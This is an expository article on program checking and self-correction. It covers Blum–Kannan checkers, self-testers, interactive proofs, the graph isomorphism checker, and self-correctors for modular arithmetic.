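# Program checking and self-correction: testing the answers of an untrusted program

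## Checking one answer instead of a whole program

Program checking is a part of theoretical computer science that studies how a user can tell whether a program's answer for one input is right. The program may be new, badly written or running on somebody else's machine. The user has only *black-box access* to it, meaning they can run it on chosen inputs but can't see its code. They also have a *specification*, an exact statement of the function the program should compute (the *target function*) or of the property an answer must have. *Self-correction*, a related technique, uses a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input.

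Manuel Blum proposed the idea in a 1988 technical report. Blum and Kannan (1989) founded the field with a conference paper, *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, and published a journal version under the same title in 1995. According to Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), they were motivated by the fact that no algorithm can verify programs in general. They settled for a guarantee on one answer at a time, and suggested building checkers into ordinary software wherever the overhead was small.

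### Proof, testing and checking

When a program multiplies two 64-bit integers by a clever, fast method, the user cannot tell by looking at the product whether it is right.

The most ambitious response is to prove the program correct on every input, but no general procedure for this can exist. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. To see why, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program computes squares. Given any program A and input i, write a new program T that first runs A on i and then returns the square of its own input. T computes squares exactly when A halts on i, so the algorithm would also decide whether A halts on i. Alan Turing had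 already shown that no algorithm can do that in every case.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs of particular programs, and people do write them, but they can take a lot of work. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, cite a 1,000-line compiler transformation whose proof ran to about 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. Another team made the same kind of transformation produce a *certificate*, extra data that lets a simple procedure confirm each answer. This took 200 more lines of code and three weeks of one person's work. AI may well change how the two approaches compare. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, wants AI-written programs to come with formal proofs, though he also counts the difficulty of specifying goals among the main obstacles to programming with AI. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2025), in *Certificates in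 AI*, favour AI systems that deliver certificates with their results. However easy proofs become to produce, a proof of a program's source code covers only that program, and it holds for a given run only if the compiler, the operating system and the hardware also worked correctly.

Most people test instead. Let $e$ be the program's *error rate*, the fraction of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which it is wrong. If a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from that distribution and compares each answer with the right one, the program passes every test with probability

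$$(1-e)^N.$$

Passing every test puts an upper bound on a program's likely error rate. A program with error rate $e$ passes $N$ independent tests with probability $(1-e)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 and using $\ln(1-e) \approx -e$ for small $e$ gives $e \approx 3/N$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. This is the 95% upper bound, because a program with a higher error rate would have failed at least one test with probability above 95%. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

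There are $2^{128}$ pairs of 64-bit integers, so a bound of 0.1% on the multiplication program's error rate still allows about $3 \times 10^{35}$ wrong products. Trying all the pairs at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. The bound also doesn't establish that the program is right on the pair the user cares about. It would limit the chance of a wrong answer if the user had drawn that pair at random from the tested distribution, but real inputs seldom arise that way. They cluster, or someone else picks them, possibly someone who knows where the program fails.

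Another weakness of testing is that the tester needs the right answers to compare with. These usually come from a second program for the same function, but Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that a mistake common enough to appear in one program is likely to appear in the other.

Checking tests a single answer and makes no claim about the program as a whole. Schoolchildren do this when they confirm a subtraction by adding the result to the number they subtracted. Kompella and Adleman (1991) note in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* that a check covers the entire computation, including the hardware and operating system, and that the same checker works for any other program for the same problem. Checking adds computation to every run.

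### Checkers, self-testers and self-correctors

Write $f$ for the target function, $P$ for the program and $x$ for the input. A *checker* for $f$ is a randomized procedure $C$ that receives $x$ and a confidence parameter $k$, and may run $P$ on any inputs it likes. Blum's original definition, which Kompella and Adleman reproduce, has two conditions. They must hold for every program $P$ that halts on all inputs, every $x$ and every positive integer $k$:

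- If $P(y) = f(y)$ for every input $y$, then $C$ accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x) \neq f(x)$, then $C$ rejects with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

The probability is only over the checker's own coin tosses, so the guarantee is a *worst-case* one that holds for every input and every program. An *average-case* guarantee would hold only for most inputs drawn from some distribution.

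Neither condition applies when $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong on some other input, so the checker may then accept or reject. This case is easy to miss because informal descriptions tend to omit it. Kompella and Adleman's introduction, for example, describes a checker that answers "correct" whenever the program is right on the given input, which is more than the formal definition a page later requires.

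A checker can reject a program even when the answer the user asked about is correct. Say a program returns 24 for 3 × 8. Part of the check might be to run it on 7 × 8 and 10 × 8 as well and see whether the first two products add up to the third. If the program returns 54 and 80, the sum is 78 and the checker rejects because of the error in 7 × 8. Acceptance is therefore evidence that the user's answer is correct, but rejection shows only that the program is wrong somewhere. Rejections of correct answers may be rare in practice. If the program errs on one in a million inputs under some distribution, and a checker makes 40 calls, each on an input drawn from that distribution, the chance that any call returns a wrong answer is at most 40 in a million. This bound does not apply to a checker whose calls follow a different distribution.

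Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld added two tools. In Warmbrand's definitions, both need a distribution $D$ on the inputs and a permitted failure probability $\beta$.

A *self-tester* estimates how often $P$ errs on random inputs, using two thresholds $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$. If the error rate of $P$ under $D$ is at most $\varepsilon_1$, the self-tester passes $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. If the rate is at least $\varepsilon_2$, it fails $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. Between the thresholds it may do either. Some gap is unavoidable because no finite sample can separate two error rates that are arbitrarily close. These guarantees hold however often $P$ errs. Unlike ordinary testing, self-testing doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. The self-tester runs $P$ on related random inputs and checks whether the results are consistent, using operations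 simpler than $f$.

A *self-corrector* assumes that the error rate of $P$ under $D$ is at most some $\varepsilon$. Given that, it returns $f(x)$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ for *every* input $x$, including those on which $P$ is always wrong. It usually splits $x$ into random pieces, runs $P$ on the pieces and recombines the results.

The self-tester and self-corrector can be combined when $\varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon$, because then any program too faulty for the self-corrector will probably fail the self-tester. Together they also give a checker, which runs the self-tester and rejects if $P$ fails. Otherwise it computes $f(x)$ with the self-corrector and accepts only if the result equals $P(x)$. Suppose $P(x)$ is wrong. If the error rate of $P$ is $\varepsilon_2$ or more, $P$ passes the self-tester with probability at most $\beta$. If the rate is lower, the self-corrector returns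 the true value with probability at least $1-\beta$, and the checker then rejects because that value differs from $P(x)$. Either way, the checker accepts the wrong answer with probability at most $\beta$. If $P$ is right everywhere, each step wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\beta$, so the checker accepts with probability at least $1-2\beta$.

All three definitions treat $P$ as a fixed function, whose answer to a given input does not depend on earlier runs. If a program made few errors during the self-test and many afterwards, the combination of self-tester and self-corrector would be unreliable, because the measured error rate would no longer apply when the self-corrector used the program.

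### The little-oh requirement

As it stands, the definition of a checker allows a trivial one for every computable function, which runs a correct program for $f$ on $x$ and compares its output with $P(x)$. This checker is useless, since anyone with a program they trusted would not need $P$.

Blum ruled it out by limiting the checker's running time. Let $T(n)$ be the time needed to compute $f$ on inputs of size $n$. Not counting the time $P$ spends on the calls, the checker must run in time $o(T(n))$ (read "little-oh of $T$"), which means that its running time divided by $T(n)$ must tend to zero as $n$ grows. If the checker makes a constant number of calls on inputs no larger than $x$, a program and its checker together then take the same order of time as any reasonable program alone.

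A checker is meant to be both fast and independent of the program it checks. If it runs faster than every correct algorithm for $f$, it cannot contain one, so, as *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) puts it, the checker is forced to be different from any algorithm for $f$. It therefore cannot be the same program run again, or a second version written by a programmer with the same misunderstanding. Rerunning the program may expose a passing hardware fault, but a bug in the code will produce the same wrong answer again. The checker can still have bugs, but they are unlikely to be the same as the program's, and because checkers are often short, they can then be proved correct by conventional methods.

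For many problems nobody knows $T(n)$, so it can be hard to tell whether a checker meets the requirement. In such cases Kompella and Adleman compare the checker with the best known algorithm and put the word "fast" in quotation marks. Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, the computation of $a^b \bmod m$ that RSA encryption is based on. The standard method takes a number of multiplications proportional to $\log b$, the length of the exponent. The checker needs a number proportional to $\log\log b + \log\log m$. For an exponent of 2,048 bits, $\log b$ is about 2,048 and $\log\log b$ is 11, so the checker appears to need far fewer multiplications.

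At that size, the checker does more work than computing the power directly. By the loop counts in the checker's pseudocode, holding the error to $2^{-20}$ takes about 19,000 multiplications in the first testing stage alone, plus the calls to the program, while direct computation takes at most about 4,100. The checker becomes faster only when exponents run to tens of thousands of bits. The little-oh condition describes only how running time grows, so a checker can satisfy it and still be slower than direct computation on the inputs people have.

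Namjoshi and Zuck object to the requirement for a different reason. It compares the time spent checking with the running time of a particular algorithm, and they think the comparison should be with the specification. On their view, a certificate is worth having if producing and validating it is simpler than checking directly that the answer meets the specification. The objection is weaker where $T(n)$ is the true difficulty of the problem, as in Kompella and Adleman's stricter version, but it applies again when Kompella and Adleman use the best known algorithm instead. Namjoshi and Zuck's alternative does not automatically make the checker independent of the program, so they ensure independence with a validator that depends only on the specification and is simple enough to be formally proved correct.

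### Provers, verifiers and repetition

Much of the theory of checking draws on *interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined in 1985. An untrusted *prover*, which may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier is trusted but has limited computing power. It tosses coins, sends the prover questions and decides whether to accept. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true statements when the prover is honest. The *soundness error* is the largest probability with which any prover can get a false statement accepted. Arora and Barak's formal definition requires the verifier to accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3.

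They illustrate this with a taste test. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur pours them into two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left, and Marla says which is which. If she can't taste the difference, she is still right with probability 1/2, so one round proves little and they repeat the test 50 times.

If a false claim survives one round with probability at most 1/2, and the verifier tosses fresh coins each time, it survives $k$ rounds with probability at most

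$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \cdots \times \tfrac12 = 2^{-k}.$$

Twenty rounds bring the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million, and fifty bring it below one in $10^{15}$. Random testing improves far more slowly. It takes three million clean tests to bring the $3/N$ bound down to one in a million, and that bound applies to the program's average error, not to the answer being checked. The checker's $2^{-k}$ applies to each wrong answer separately, so if a program gave a million wrong answers, the checker would accept about one of them at $k = 20$.

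The rule "reject if any round fails" works because an honest prover never fails a round. *Lecture 10*, a set of UC Davis course notes on program checking, makes this part of the definition by requiring the checker always to accept a correct program. If an honest prover passed each round with probability 0.9, the rule would usually reject it, because it would pass twenty rounds in a row only about 12% of the time. Taking the majority verdict instead solves this and still reduces both kinds of error exponentially, but it needs more rounds. If each round accepts an honest prover with probability 2/3 and a dishonest one with probability 1/3, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below one in a million after about 250 rounds, where twenty were enough before.

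An interactive proof can be turned into a checker by using the program $P$ as the prover. The checker acts as the verifier and gets the prover's replies by running $P$ on suitable inputs. Soundness carries over because the proof holds up against every possible prover, including a buggy program. Completeness is harder, because the honest prover in many interactive proofs has to do more difficult computations than the problem itself requires, and a correct program for $f$ can only compute $f$. Arora and Barak state that a problem has a checker whenever it has an interactive proof whose honest prover needs only correct answers to that same problem. Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to a relabelling of their points, meets this condition.

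## Graph isomorphism: checking a program that says two graphs differ

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the vertices of one can turn it into the other. For example, on vertices numbered 1 to 4, the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 form the path 1–2–3–4, and the edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3 form the path 2–4–1–3. The two graphs have no edge in common, but renaming vertex 1 as 2, 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 3 turns the first into the second. A star with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4 has as many vertices and edges as the paths, but it isn't isomorphic to them, because three of its edges meet at one vertex and at most two meet at any vertex of a path.

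An isomorphism from $G_1$ to $G_2$ is a one-to-one renaming $\pi$ of the vertices such that $u$ and $v$ share an edge in $G_1$ exactly when $\pi(u)$ and $\pi(v)$ share one in $G_2$. A program for graph isomorphism receives two graphs and answers "isomorphic" or "not isomorphic". Graphs with $n$ vertices allow $n!$ renamings, which is 24 for four vertices and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty, so a user can't check the answer for large graphs by trying them all.

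Anyone who has the right renaming can prove that two graphs are isomorphic, but proving that they differ is harder. A simple feature, such as the star's three-edge vertex, sometimes distinguishes them, but in hard cases the graphs agree on every such feature. Rao (2012) notes in *Interactive Proofs* that nobody knows whether every non-isomorphic pair has a short certificate. Blum and Kannan's checker therefore treats the two answers differently.

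### If the program says "isomorphic"

The program answers only yes or no, so the checker has to extract the renaming through further calls. In Arora and Barak's outline, the checker changes the graphs gradually and calls the program again after each change. One way to change a graph is to mark a vertex by attaching a cluster of new vertices, all joined to one another, with a single edge from the cluster to the marked vertex. If the cluster has more than $n$ vertices, no part of the original graph can be mistaken for it.

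The checker attaches a marker of $n+1$ vertices to vertex 1 of $G_1$ and another of the same size to some vertex $v$ of $G_2$. It then runs the program on the marked graphs, which are isomorphic if and only if some isomorphism from $G_1$ to $G_2$ takes 1 to $v$. If the program outputs "not isomorphic", the checker moves the second marker to another vertex of $G_2$. Once the program outputs "isomorphic", the checker leaves both markers in place and continues with vertex 2, using markers of $n+2$ vertices to distinguish them from the first pair.

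With the two paths above and a correct program, the checker first seeks a match for vertex 1, an end of the first path. It tries vertex 1 of the second path, which lies in the middle, and the program returns no. It then tries vertex 2, an end, and the program returns yes. For vertex 2 of the first path, it tries 1, 3 and 4, and only 4 works, because 4 is the neighbour of 2 in the second path. Vertex 3 then maps to 1 and vertex 4 to 3, each on the first try, for a total of seven calls. The worst case is $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ calls, or 5,050 for graphs of 100 vertices, and the graphs in those calls grow with each marker.

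Finally, the checker applies the renaming to $G_1$ and compares the result with $G_2$ edge by edge. If they match, the checker accepts, and the graphs are certainly isomorphic even if the program made mistakes. If they don't match, or if the program rules out every candidate for some vertex, the program has made an error and the checker rejects. This branch uses no randomness, and its soundness error is zero because no renaming can make non-isomorphic graphs match.

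All these calls would be unnecessary if the specification required the program to return the renaming along with the answer "isomorphic". Arvind and Torán, in *A nonadaptive NC Checker for Permutation Group Intersection*, report Blum and Kannan's observation that an extended version of a problem is often harder to solve but easier to check, because its output contains more information. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two integers $x$ and $y$. An extended program returns the divisor $g$ together with integers $a$ and $b$ such that $ax + by = g$. The user checks that $g$ divides both $x$ and $y$ and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of $x$ and $y$ also divides $ax + by$, so none can be larger than $g$. Blum and Kannan gave a checker for the extended problem in a few lines, and it runs fast on parallel machines. They left open whether the plain problem has such a checker,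 and the eventual solution required substantial number theory.

### If the program says "not isomorphic"

Here there is no renaming to look for. The checker instead repeats the following round $k$ times:

1. Toss a fair coin to pick $G_1$ or $G_2$, and keep the choice hidden from the program.
2. Shuffle the labels of the chosen graph, with all $n!$ renamings equally likely, and call the result $H$.
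3. Ask the program whether $G_1$ and $H$ are isomorphic.
4. If the choice was $G_1$, require the answer "isomorphic". If it was $G_2$, require "not isomorphic". Reject if the program gives the other answer.

The checker accepts if the program passes every round. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a program that is correct on every input always passes, because a shuffled $G_1$ is isomorphic to $G_1$ and a shuffled $G_2$ is not.

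Now suppose the program is wrong, so that the graphs are isomorphic and some renaming $\pi$ turns $G_1$ into $G_2$. Let $\sigma$ be the random shuffle. If the checker picked $G_2$, the program receives

$$H = \sigma(G_2) = \sigma(\pi(G_1)).$$

As $\sigma$ runs through all $n!$ renamings, "first $\pi$, then $\sigma$" also takes each renaming exactly once. A shuffled $G_2$ therefore has the same distribution as a shuffled $G_1$, so given $H$, the chance that the checker picked $G_1$ is still 1/2. Whatever the program answers, exactly one of the two picks makes that answer acceptable, so the program passes the round with probability exactly 1/2. Each round uses new coin tosses, so the program passes all $k$ rounds with probability $2^{-k}$, regardless of the size of the graphs. For $k = 20$ this is 1 in 1,048,576.

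Consider a program with a bug that makes it answer "not isomorphic" whenever two graphs have no edge in common. Asked about the paths 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3, it wrongly says they differ. There are 12 ways to label a four-vertex path, since the 24 orders of the labels give each path twice, once in each direction. Whichever path the checker picks, $H$ is any one of these 12 with equal probability. The only one that has no edge in common with 1–2–3–4 is 2–4–1–3 itself, so the program says "isomorphic" for 11 of the 12. If the checker picked the first path, the program passes with probability 11/12. If it picked the second, the program passes only when it says "not isomorphic", with probability 1/12. The average is

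$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{11}{12} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac12.$$

The rounds with the second path catch this program most often. A checker that shuffled only the first path would catch it with probability 1/12 per round, and would still miss it after 20 rounds about 18% of the time. With larger graphs, a bug might affect one labelling in billions, and such a checker would almost never find it. The real checker also shuffles the second graph. If that graph differed from the first, as the program claims, every shuffled copy of it would differ too, and a program that errs on few labellings contradicts this in almost every such round.

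Arora and Barak's version makes two comparisons per round, $H$ with $G_1$ and $H$ with $G_2$, and exactly one answer should be yes. For 10 of the 12 labellings, the faulty program answers yes to both and the checker catches it, so its chance of passing a round falls from 1/2 to 1/12. The guaranteed bound is still 1/2, because another program could answer yes to every comparison with $G_1$ and no to every comparison of a shuffled graph with $G_2$.

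The proof needs a properly random shuffle. A checker that only swaps two labels can accept a wrong answer from a program that outputs "isomorphic" only when two graphs are equal or one swap apart. This program also wrongly outputs "not isomorphic" for the two paths, because turning one into the other takes three swaps. It outputs "isomorphic" for every one-swap shuffle of the first path and "not isomorphic" for every one-swap shuffle of the second, so it passes all 20 rounds.

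The proof doesn't require the program to be a fixed function. A program that adapted its answers to earlier rounds would be no more likely to pass the check, because the coin in each round is independent of everything the program has received. The definitions of checking don't require a checker to handle such programs, but it matters if the program runs on a server that someone else controls.

Shuffling the labels can also correct some errors. For the program with the shared-edge bug, a user can repeatedly relabel both paths at random and ask again, then take the majority answer. Each answer is wrong with probability 1/12, but the majority of 15 answers is wrong less than once in 100,000 times. This doesn't give a full self-corrector for graph isomorphism, because relabelling changes only the names of the vertices, and a program may be wrong about a pair of graphs under every labelling.

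### The same protocol with an all-powerful prover

The second branch comes from an interactive proof that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson presented in 1986. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its vertex labels and sends the result to the prover, which has to identify the graph it came from. A prover with unlimited computing power can always do this if the graphs are not isomorphic, but any prover can only guess if they are.

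The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Without them, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation, and that transcript would be a certificate anyone could check (Rao; Arora and Barak). An interactive proof of non-isomorphism without coin tosses would therefore supply a short certificate, which nobody has found.

In the checker, the program takes the prover's place. An isomorphism program doesn't accept the question of which graph a renamed copy came from, but it does accept the question of whether the copy is isomorphic to $G_1$, and the answer to that is enough. The honest prover therefore needs only correct answers to isomorphism questions, which is the extra requirement that checking places on an interactive proof. In the general theorem, which Arvind and Torán credit to Blum and Kannan, this requirement applies to proofs of both yes and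 no answers. To prove a yes answer here, the prover sends the renaming, which it can find with markers. The theorem also gives checkers for the permanent of a matrix and for quantified Boolean formulas, but no checker is yet known for satisfiability.

### Private and public coins

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's verifier must keep its coin toss private, since a prover that saw it would pass every round. In a *public-coin* proof, the verifier sends only its coin tosses and keeps nothing secret. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any private-coin proof has a public-coin counterpart with at most two more messages.

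For non-isomorphism, the public-coin proof replaces the guessing game with an estimate of the size of a set. Arora and Barak define $S$ as the set of all pairs $(H, \rho)$ in which $H$ is a relabelled copy of $G_1$ or $G_2$, and $\rho$ is a renaming that leaves $H$ unchanged. Including $\rho$ ensures that every $n$-vertex graph contributes exactly $n!$ pairs, however symmetric it is. For example, a four-vertex path has 12 labelled copies, and two renamings leave each of them unchanged (doing nothing, and reversing the path), which makes 24 pairs. A four-vertex star has 4 labelled copies, each with 6 such renamings, which also makes 24. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are isomorphic, they contribute the same pairs, so $|S| = n!$. Otherwise, $|S| = 2 \cdot n!$. The prover therefore only has to convince the verifier that $|S|$ is $2 \cdot n!$ rather than $n!$.

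It does so by *hashing*, or assigning each member of the set $S$ a short string of bits in a random-looking way. The verifier publicly draws a random hash function $h$ and a random target string $y$. The prover must return a member of $S$ that $h$ sends to $y$, and the renaming that proves it belongs to $S$. A larger set is more likely to have such a member.

For a path and a star, $S$ has 48 members, and the protocol uses 7-bit strings, of which there are 128. If the graphs had been two paths, the 24 members of $S$ could have covered at most 24 of the strings, and the prover would have succeeded with probability at most 24/128, or about 0.19. With 48 members the expected number of hits on $y$ is 48/128, but this counts a target twice when two members land on it. The verifier draws $h$ from a *pairwise independent* family, in which any two members both land on $y$ with probability only $1/128^2$.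 The chance of success is then at least

$$\frac{48}{128} - \binom{48}{2}\frac{1}{128^2} \approx 0.31.$$

One round gives little evidence, so the verifier runs many and compares the fraction that succeed with a threshold. Arora and Barak set this threshold at 0.6 times 48/128, or 0.225. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error probability below one in a million after about 5,000 rounds, compared with 20 for the private-coin version. Even an honest prover fails most rounds. A more elaborate version of the protocol restores the guarantee that the verifier always accepts an honest prover.

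The main difficulty for checking is that the prover must search $2 \cdot n!$ members of $S$ for one that hashes to $y$. For 20 vertices, that is about $5 \times 10^{18}$ candidates. An isomorphism program can confirm that a graph belongs to $S$, but its answers don't depend on hash values, so they give no obvious help with the search. With a satisfiability program, the prover could find a suitable member one bit at a time, by testing whether any begins with a 0 or a 1, fixing that bit, and moving to the next. Arora and Barak say only that the prover's task "seems harder" than deciding isomorphism, and they list whether a weaker prover would be enough as an open problem.

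A checker can avoid the difficulty by using private coins. It can easily hide its coin tosses because it runs the program itself and passes it only graphs. The $2^{-k}$ bound doesn't cover a program that can read the checker's memory or predict its random-number generator, perhaps because the program and the checker run on the same machine and use the same seed.

### Asking every question at once

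The $k$ shuffled graphs of the second branch don't depend on the program's answers, so the checker can send them all together. Such a checker is called *nonadaptive*, and it suits a program that runs on a distant server or on many processors. In *Graph Isomorphism Is Probably Not NPC*, a set of lecture slides, the verifier sends $n$ shuffled graphs in one message and requires $n$ correct guesses in reply. Seeing the graphs together doesn't help a prover when $G_1$ and $G_2$ are isomorphic, because each hidden coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, and the chance of guessing them all is $2^{-n}$.

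The search for a renaming is harder to do by asking all the questions at once. In the marker method, every question about vertex 2 depends on which partner the checker found for vertex 1. Suppose the checker instead asked all $n^2$ questions of the form "can $u$ go to $v$?" in advance. For the two paths, it would learn that vertices 1 and 4 can each go to 2 or 3, but sending both to 2 isn't a renaming. The yes answers come from different isomorphisms, and the checker can't tell which answers belong to the same one.

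Arvind and Torán overcame this obstacle in a related problem about *permutation groups*, which are collections of renamings closed under combination and reversal. The problem is to decide whether two given groups of renamings of the points 1 to $n$ share any renaming other than the one that changes nothing. They ask questions that only one renaming can satisfy. If the groups do share such a renaming, let $i$ be the largest number for which some shared renaming moves $i$ but leaves every point before it alone. For any $j$, at most one shared renaming can leave the points before $i$ alone and send $i$ to $j$. If there were two, applying one and then undoing the other would give a shared renaming that also left $i$ alone. By the choice of $i$, that could only be the renaming that changes nothing, so the two would be the same.

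The right $i$ isn't known beforehand, so the checker makes queries for all possible values of $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$ in parallel, at most $n^4$ in total. Each query tests whether there is a shared renaming that leaves the points before $i$ unchanged, sends $i$ to $j$ and sends $k$ to $l$. The checker then uses the answers to find the right $i$, chooses a $j$ that works and collects the value of $l$ for each $k$. All the yes answers it uses must come from one renaming.

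Arvind and Torán used this search and a one-exchange proof for the opposite answer to build a nonadaptive checker, one that makes all its queries at once, that runs in NC. NC is the class of computations that a polynomial number of processors can finish in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size. Blum and Kannan had already shown that the P-complete problems, the hardest ones solvable in polynomial time, have nonadaptive NC checkers. Most theorists believe that no NC algorithm can solve these problems, so Arora and Barak count the result as evidence that checking is easier than computing.

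A simpler remedy for graph isomorphism is to change the specification so that the program returns a renaming of the vertices whenever it answers "isomorphic". The checker then needs no further calls to check that answer, and it can check an answer of "not isomorphic" by sending all its shuffled graphs in one batch.

### How hard the problem is

Programs such as Brendan McKay's Nauty have long made graph isomorphism easy in practice for most graphs, but the worst case has been much harder. According to *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026), the best proven bound for decades was roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, from work by László Babai and Eugene Luks in 1983. Babai's 2016 algorithm reduced this to *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$. The exponent in a polynomial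 bound stays fixed as $n$ grows, while in $n^{\log n}$, with logarithms to base 2, it rises from about 10 at a thousand vertices to about 20 at a million.

Babai had to repair one recursive step before the bound held, and Harald Helfgott's account of the corrected algorithm gives the running time as $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, improved this to

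$$\exp(O((\log n)^2)) = n^{O(\log n)}.$$

If no vertex has more than $d$ edges, their time bound is $n^{O(\log d)}$. No known algorithm runs in polynomial time on all graphs.

They also examined an earlier preprint by Du that stated the same $n^{O(\log n)}$ bound, and found an infinite family of graphs on which one of its tests fails. A checker could catch wrong answers caused by such a failure. It would not have revealed the gap in the running-time analysis in Babai's first version, because a checker tests only answers.

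Graph isomorphism is in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates, but theorists doubt that it is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. The main argument uses the public-coin protocol. Suppose graph isomorphism were NP-complete. Then any statement of the form "for every $y$, $\varphi(x,y)$ holds" could be translated into a claim that two graphs, which depend on $x$, are not isomorphic. Now take a statement of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $\varphi(x,y)$ holds", where $x$ has $n$ bits. In the protocol's improved form, a convincing reply exists for every sequence of coin tosses if the claim is true, and for less than a $2^{-n}$ fraction of the sequences if it is false. So if the statement is true, some $x$ has a convincing reply to every sequence. If it is false, the claim is false for all $2^n$ choices of $x$, and their convincing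 replies together can't cover every sequence, so for some sequence no $x$ has a convincing reply. The statement is therefore equivalent to one of the form "for every sequence of coin tosses there are an $x$ and a reply that convince the verifier".

So every "there is, for every" statement could be rewritten as a "for every, there is" statement. This would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes built from such alternations, and most theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.

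A second argument that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is now the number of variables. *Graph Isomorphism Is Probably Not NPC* points out that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, its quasi-polynomial algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which would contradict the hypothesis. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which runs in time about $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent is still close to $n$, far from the power of $\log n$ that a quasi-polynomial algorithm would need, so graph isomorphism may well not be NP-complete, but the hypothesis can no longer be used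 to show it. The argument from the polynomial hierarchy never relied on the hypothesis.

The unsettled complexity also affects whether the checker meets Blum's little-oh requirement. Not counting the time the program spends on its calls, the checker runs in polynomial time, which is faster than $n^{\log n}$ for large enough graphs. It therefore meets the requirement when compared with the best proven bound for all graphs, but it would fail if someone found a fast enough polynomial-time algorithm.

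On typical inputs, the checker may take longer than solving the problem again. Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved in *Random Graph Isomorphism* (1980) that a naive linear-time method works for almost all graphs, because in almost every large graph the vertices with the most edges all have different numbers of edges. Random graphs are therefore poor test cases. A program that used the naive method and answered "not isomorphic" whenever the method failed would pass nearly any test on random graphs, but it would be wrong on many pairs of highly symmetric graphs. The checker would reject each of those wrong answers with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$.

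## Modular arithmetic: testing on random inputs and correcting the rest

Relabelling can't correct a program that is wrong about every copy of a pair of graphs. Arithmetic modulo $n$, which keeps only remainders after division by $n$, is easier to work with because adding a random remainder to $x$ gives every possible remainder with equal probability, whatever $x$ is. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used this property to build both a self-corrector and a self-tester.

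### Correcting a linear function

A function $f$ is *linear*, or a *homomorphism*, if $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Multiplication by a fixed number modulo $n$ is an example. For any $r$, a linear function satisfies

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

The self-corrector picks $r$ at random, runs the program $P$ on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second result from the first. Say $f(x) = 37x \bmod 101$ and $P$ is always wrong on $x = 5$, where the right answer is 84. With $r = 60$, the corrector gets $f(65) = 82$ and $f(60) = 99$ from $P$, and $82 - 99 = -17$, which is 84 modulo 101. It runs $P$ on 5 only if $r$ is 0 or 5.

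The input $r$ is chosen uniformly at random. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006) explain in *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 2* that $x+r$ is also uniformly random, because $x+r$ equals a given value $v$ for exactly one choice of $r$, namely $v - x$. If $P$ has error rate $e$ on uniform inputs, each call is wrong with probability $e$, so the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most $2e$. This bound holds even though the two inputs are closely related, because adding the two probabilities doesn't require the errors to be independent. The corrector repeats the trial with new values of $r$ and returns the most common answer.

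### Multiplication modulo n

Multiplication has two inputs, and the corrector splits both. It draws $x_1$ and $y_1$ at random, sets $x_2 = x - x_1$ and $y_2 = y - y_1$ modulo $n$, and computes

$$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2 \pmod n,$$

using $P$ for the four products. To multiply 17 by 23 modulo 101, it might split 17 into 60 and 58 (which add up to 118, or 17 modulo 101) and 23 into 90 and 34. The four products are 47, 20, 69 and 53. They add up to 189, which is 88 modulo 101, and so is $17 \times 23 = 391$.

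Each of the four calls is on a uniformly random pair, so a trial goes wrong with probability at most $4e$. For an error rate of 1%, that is 4%. With 11 independent trials, the majority can be wrong only if at least six trials are, and the probability of this is at most

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.04^k\, 0.96^{11-k} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6}.$$

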